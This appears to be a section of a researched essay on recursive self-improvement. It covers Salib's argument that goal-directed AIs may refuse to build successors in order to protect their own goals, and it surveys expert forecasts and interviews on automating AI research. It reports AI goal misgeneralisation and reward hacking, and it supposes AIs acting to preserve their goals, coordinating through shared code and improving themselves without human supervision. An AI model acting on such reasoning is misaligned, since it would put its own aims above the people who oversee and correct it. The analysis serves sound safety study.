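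All of this assumes that an AI able to improve itself would try to. The usual argument is that greater ability helps with almost any aim. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

The law professor Peter Salib disagrees. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that self-improvement may not even be difficult, and argues that most AIs capable of it would have good reason to refrain. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they can't be sure that it will share their aims. An AI considering a more capable successor is in the same position. (Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would behave, and the argument doesn't depend on AIs having feelings.)

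Salib thinks an AI couldn't rely on giving its successor its own goal, because training a system on a goal doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt it. In one experiment, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key, but it learned to value the keys themselves. Keys were always scarce during training. When researchers put the AI in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

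Salib applies this to an AI that people reward for making paper clips. The AI might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would do better on the original reward, but it would also be better at getting metal, which it would waste by the first AI's standard. The first AI can't simply copy its actual values into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

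Replying to readers on the AI Alignment Forum who had raised the possibility, petersalib argued that retraining itself would be no safer for an AI than building a separate system. If the modifications changed its goals, the AI would want to keep the new ones and would not change back. He allowed that there might be some way to foresee such a shift and stop just before it. Exact copies would share the original's goals, but they would be competitors if the goal were "maximise the metal that *I* bend".

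Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its aims. He expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can follow the argument about dangerous AI, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects progress to pause at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were the easiest of the three, an AI could improve itself without risking its aims, but then people could probably have made it safe already.

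The argument is strongest for an AI that trains a new model from scratch, and much weaker for improvements that need fewer resources. An AI that rewrites its harness keeps the same weights and can compare the old and new versions before choosing. An AI that finds a faster way to do its own arithmetic can check that the answers are the same. Salib calls a similar case, an AI that improves only its hardware, relatively low-risk, though he thinks a large enough increase in speed could itself change what a system prioritises. Harness changes aren't perfectly safe either. AIDE²'s rewrites reduced reward hacking although the grade didn't reward that, and an unplanned change could as easily have increased it. Still, the improvements most feasible outside a laboratory are mostly those that give an AI the least reason to hesitate.

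An AI might also not reason as Salib describes. Language models can explain his argument without necessarily acting on it. Several of the models that Fan and colleagues tested edited their own weights, but this is weak evidence because they were following instructions and may have had no lasting aims to protect. Salib excludes systems with no model of their own goals from his argument, and warns that people could use such systems to improve AI. A small group could do this with a downloaded model. The group would then decide whether to build a successor, and the model's view of that successor would matter only if it resisted.

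Even an AI that accepted the argument might improve itself if it expected a competitor to do so, because it could decide that refraining was the greater risk, much as laboratories do now. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people, because they could show one another their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. He also expected the first AI capable of self-improvement to be alone, or nearly so. That looks less likely now that several companies have models of similar ability and downloadable models follow within months. If even one AI that was indifferent to the danger started improving itself, the cautious ones would have to stop it or fall behind.

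The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic isn't evidence against Salib's prediction of a pause, because people decided to build those models. He predicted what an AI would do if the decision were its own, and so far no AI has been in that position.

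## What experts expect and why they disagree

Few interviewed experts rule out an AI that improves itself without supervision. The experts disagree about how soon it could happen and whether progress would then speed up or stall. Their forecasts can reflect things that no benchmark measures, including unpublished work inside companies. But experts read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements.

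### Forecasts with dates

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI could plausibly build its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a blog post that quotes his essay at length, gives his reasons. AI can write almost any program and work alone on tasks that would take a person tens of hours. It is getting better at the core tasks of AI development, and it can manage teams of other AI systems. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said he expected the trend to speed up, if anything. He admits it is hard to tell whether AI's successes in science and engineering come from inventiveness or rote learning.

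Arun Rao, a critic whom the blog post also quotes, replied that automating pieces of AI research is different from running the whole process of improving a frontier model. He pointed to ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models try to recreate large programs such as the SQLite database. No model had fully completed any of its tasks. The post answers that the best model had nearly completed most of them, and that models usually master a new benchmark within a few generations. This is a fair answer about the benchmark, but it doesn't address Rao's main point, because a model could master every separate task and still need people to decide what to do next.

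Anthropic, Clark's company, has been more cautious. In June 2026 it wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic described three scenarios and thought the most likely was one in which AI keeps speeding up engineering while people keep control of research. This is hard to reconcile with Clark's estimate unless the scenarios cover a shorter period, or people keep control of research that AI could do without them. The second explanation is possible because Clark's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not what companies will let it do.

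Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or attract investors, so a target isn't the same as a forecast. OpenAI says it met its target for the previous step, the automated research intern, which makes the 2028 date somewhat more credible, although OpenAI judged its own success.

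Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects a longer wait than Clark. In July 2026 he told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, 2026). If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it would be about 15% by the end of 2028, a quarter of Clark's figure. The two men may not have had exactly the same system in mind.

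Both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 19 others. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, "and possibly all of it", and that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. People whose estimates differ fourfold can sign the same text because "possibly" is consistent with both 15% and 60%.

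All these forecasts are about what AI could do with a well-funded developer's resources, so none implies that a small group could do the same by 2028.

### Asking groups of experts

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to get more carefully defined forecasts. It asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The main question was whether effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018.

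| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about the acceleration once they assumed that AI could do the month-long projects, which suggests they had mostly disagreed about when AI would be able to do them. More surprisingly, both still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. One reason may be that neither group expected physical computing power to grow much faster than before. If computing power and algorithms had each supplied half of past growth, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast to triple overall growth.

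METR considers the results only suggestive, because the samples were tiny and participants' answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding covers only one company and uses a different baseline, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% estimate look rather low.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

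In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, the interviewer, Severin Field (2026), reports that 12 of the 21 people who addressed the question expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Yet 16 of all 25 interviewees expressed doubts at some point about whether the improvements would compound, so at least three people must have done both. A passing doubt was enough to count, so the 16 were not all firm sceptics.

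Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. Owen (2024) asked researchers similar questions for Epoch AI in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* and found that they disagreed substantially about dates, and their views have not converged after two years of rapid progress.

### The questions behind the disagreement

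Participants in the Georgetown workshop of July 2025 often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures:

- AI does a growing share of the research, and each obstacle gives way as progress speeds up. A 20% gain in productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but each round of work yields too little to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off early.
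- AI automates some tasks and never manages others, so people continue to set the pace.
- AI automates today's tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Someone who holds the first picture expects people to drop out of the process. Progress could also be very fast in the last picture, but people would be at the centre of it.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a groundbreaking idea is just a better version of the ideas AI already has. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues described AI research as a "humongous search" through the decisions that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student disagreed and argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will shift a paradigm. That also makes it hard to train a model to have such ideas. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished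 between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

Two of the interviewees thought that AI could easily produce enough ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford, largely agrees. He told Schlak in June 2026 that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". His other reason for doubt is that people still decide which part of the code to improve, whereas a truly autonomous system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the intermediate goals itself. Clune replies that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He compares self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, shortly before it became convincing.

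The tests of research agents support both sides. Models chose experiments well when scores came back quickly but did badly without that feedback, which is the case Yang and the PhD student had in mind.

Experts also disagree about whether compute would limit progress, a possibility that came up in 11 of the interviews. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They use the central estimates of the return to research that Ho and Whitfill collected, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, and assume that no other bottleneck appears. They accept that compute might be one, because Whitfill and Wu's data would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow along with frontier models.

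Some apparent disagreements about self-improvement are about its effects on other fields. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the sceptic Tom Reed argues that much of the data an AI would need to become superhuman at other work doesn't exist yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could soon run a chip factory, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could improve AI, because AI laboratories already have detailed records of their own research.

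### What would change their minds

Field and colleagues asked what observations would change people's views. The table compares some of the answers with the position in late 2026.

| Observation | Who suggested it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do tasks that take a person 40 hours | Frontier company researcher | He expected about five more doublings, which would take until spring 2027 at one every four months. Tests now have too few long tasks to measure this well |
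| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | The Riemann proof is far longer, though Lean can check every line of a proof |
| AI trains a 7-billion-parameter model with very little help | Nonprofit researcher | A-Evolve-Training ran a mid-sized model's post-training, but not its pretraining |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | The same nonprofit researcher | METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 2.6 times |
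| Models get better at judging ideas in fields they weren't trained on | Researcher at a large technology company | Mixed: good progress with quick feedback, weak results without it |
| AI proposes a new approach to post-training and shows that it works at 30 billion parameters | PhD student | Agents have improved existing methods, which is a smaller step |

The PhD student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas expected the last of these within a year or two, so it might not change the student's mind. Field also lists top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones AI has passed since the interviews. But one interviewee was already citing those scores as recent, so they shouldn't count as a later test of anyone's view.

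Nearly all the published answers describe evidence that would make a doubter more confident, and it is much harder to find an observation that would make a believer change their mind. The closest is probably a finding that experiments have to get larger as frontier models do, given what Chan and colleagues say would follow. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work. If they do, that would favour the fourth picture.

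The workshop's participants could usually explain away evidence against their views. In 2025 models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could take as a sign of limited intelligence, while a believer could blame poor software tools. Believers saw each newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest, but sceptics could reply that AI was automating only the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

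METR's forecasters gave very different answers depending on the evidence they were considering. The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration stayed at about 20% if AI beat people at month-long projects, but they thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They evidently didn't think that beating people at month-long projects meant AI could replace researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even if the panel agreed.

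### How far to trust the forecasts

Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reports that the people building AI fear progress will soon "accelerate violently", and asks whether we should believe them. Some of them would profit if investors believed them. Clune's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, raised more than $650 million within a few months. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes another company, Discovery Loop, which has Google's backing and plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures.

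However, financial interest doesn't explain the forecasts very well. Clune gave a much lower figure than Clark, and Yang was days away from starting a job at OpenAI when he explained his doubts. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing it. Employees trying to impress investors would be unlikely to make that request, although it places little burden on their companies until such tools exist.

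Because the interview participants were anonymous, they could not use their answers to promote their employers. Company researchers still mostly saw a clear path, so they probably believe it. They have watched colleagues' predictions of failure turn out wrong, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Academics face pressures too. One professor said that scepticism was part of the culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

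The sample is a poor guide to how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, some from a training programme in AI safety. They asked for people who disagreed, but researchers who don't take the subject seriously are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it.

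Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues for trusting the people who have warned about AI for ten years, because events have proved them right while critics kept predicting that AI would stop improving. Sceptics have made some bad mistakes. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* describes one from 2025, when its author followed the researcher Ege Erdil in arguing that if intelligence were enough, OpenAI's o3 model should already have been finding new insights in mathematics. The author had largely dropped this argument by the following year, before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the same author remembers thinking, after a program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, that reinforcement learning would soon solve much messier problems, which it didn't. And in 1965 I. J. Good thought that someone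 would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Bregman's argument also gives the successful forecasters too much credit. If AI improves steadily for ten years, anyone who predicted steady improvement will be right every year, but about the same thing each time. Self-sustaining acceleration would break that trend, and nobody has a record of predicting such a break in AI.
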